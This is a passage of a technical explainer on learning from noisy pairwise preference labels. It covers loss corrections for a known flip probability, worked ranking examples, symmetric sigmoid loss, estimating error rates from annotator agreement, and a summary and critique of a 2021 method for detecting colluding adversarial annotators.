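At p = 0.2, the loss for the reported preference has a weight of 1.33, and the loss for the opposite preference has a weight of −0.33. At p = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2. On average, the weighted sum equals the loss from honest comparisons, and the same correction does this for a GAN's generator that is given p.

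Without the correction, a flip rate below one half still leaves the better answer in each pair with the majority, but it makes every preference look weaker, which can change the overall ranking. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer C 99 per cent of the time, and prefer B to D and D to C 90 per cent of the time each. The odds for A over C are 99 to 1. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, so the odds for B over C are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and A ranks above B. Flips at p = 0.2 turn 99 per cent into 79.4 per cent and 90 per cent into 74 per cent. The odds over C are now 3.9 to 1 for A and 2.85 × 2.85 = 8.1 to 1 for B, so B ranks above A. The corrected loss restores the original order.

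The learner needs to know p, and overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. If people report a preference for an answer with frequency s and the learner assumes a flip probability of q, the correction is equivalent to estimating the true share as

(s − q)/(1 − 2q).

Suppose the true share is 90 per cent. If p is 0.4, s is 58 per cent, and a learner that assumes q = 0.2 estimates the true share at 63 per cent, which is too low but still above one half. If p is 0.2, s is 74 per cent, and a learner that assumes q = 0.4 estimates it at 170 per cent. No score corresponds to a share above 100 per cent, so the loss keeps falling as m grows, and the model becomes more and more certain.

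Even with the right p, the corrected loss on a single comparison, ℓ(m) − mp/(1 − 2p), can fall without limit because the second term dominates when m is large. This problem disappears if many people judge the same pair, because the true and false reports balance. But a large model that sees each pair only once can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of every reported preference, including the false ones. The cause is an unbounded logarithmic loss, as with the standard GAN under flips.

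A symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m), avoids both problems. It stays between 0 and 1 and, as in classification, the learner doesn't need to know p. But it discards information about how strong a preference is. If 60 per cent of people truly prefer an answer, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the model is completely certain that the answer is preferred, just as the best discriminator for a symmetric objective outputs only 0 or 1.

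### Annotators who agree with each other

Researchers can estimate the flip probability by having several annotators answer the same questions. If two annotators make independent errors and are each right with probability a, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability a² + (1 − a)². This is 68 per cent both when a = 0.8 and when a = 0.2. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these cases, but assuming that annotators are right more than half the time rules out a = 0.2.

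Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use agreement rates to find annotators who give false answers on purpose. These adversaries can see all the questions and coordinate their answers, but can't see the honest annotators' answers. Honest annotators have stable error rates, do better than guessing, and make independent errors.

Under these assumptions, honest annotators' agreement rates follow a simple mathematical pattern that adversaries' rates generally do not fit. The method uses this pattern to divide the annotators into two groups. Deciding which group is honest requires knowing either that most annotators are honest or that one particular annotator is trustworthy. The method needs more than K² honest annotators when there are K possible answers, so with a trusted annotator, five honest people among a hundred could in principle be enough for yes-or-no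 questions.

After dividing the annotators, the method merges the suspected adversaries' answers into a single vote and counts it alongside the honest group's votes. A large group of colluding annotators therefore has no more votes than one person, and an honest annotator whom the method wrongly suspects still has some influence.

Traganitis and Giannakis assume, without testing it, that honest errors are independent. Suppose one question in ten is misleading and every annotator gets it wrong, while on the other questions each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time. Each annotator's real error rate is then 28 per cent. Two annotators agree on all the misleading questions and on 68 per cent of the rest, or 71.2 per cent overall, from which the independence formula gives an estimated flip probability of only 17 per cent. Knowing the real rate would not solve the problem, because the correction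 assumes that errors are spread evenly over the questions. Adding annotators eliminates the errors on the ordinary questions but leaves the majority wrong on every misleading one.
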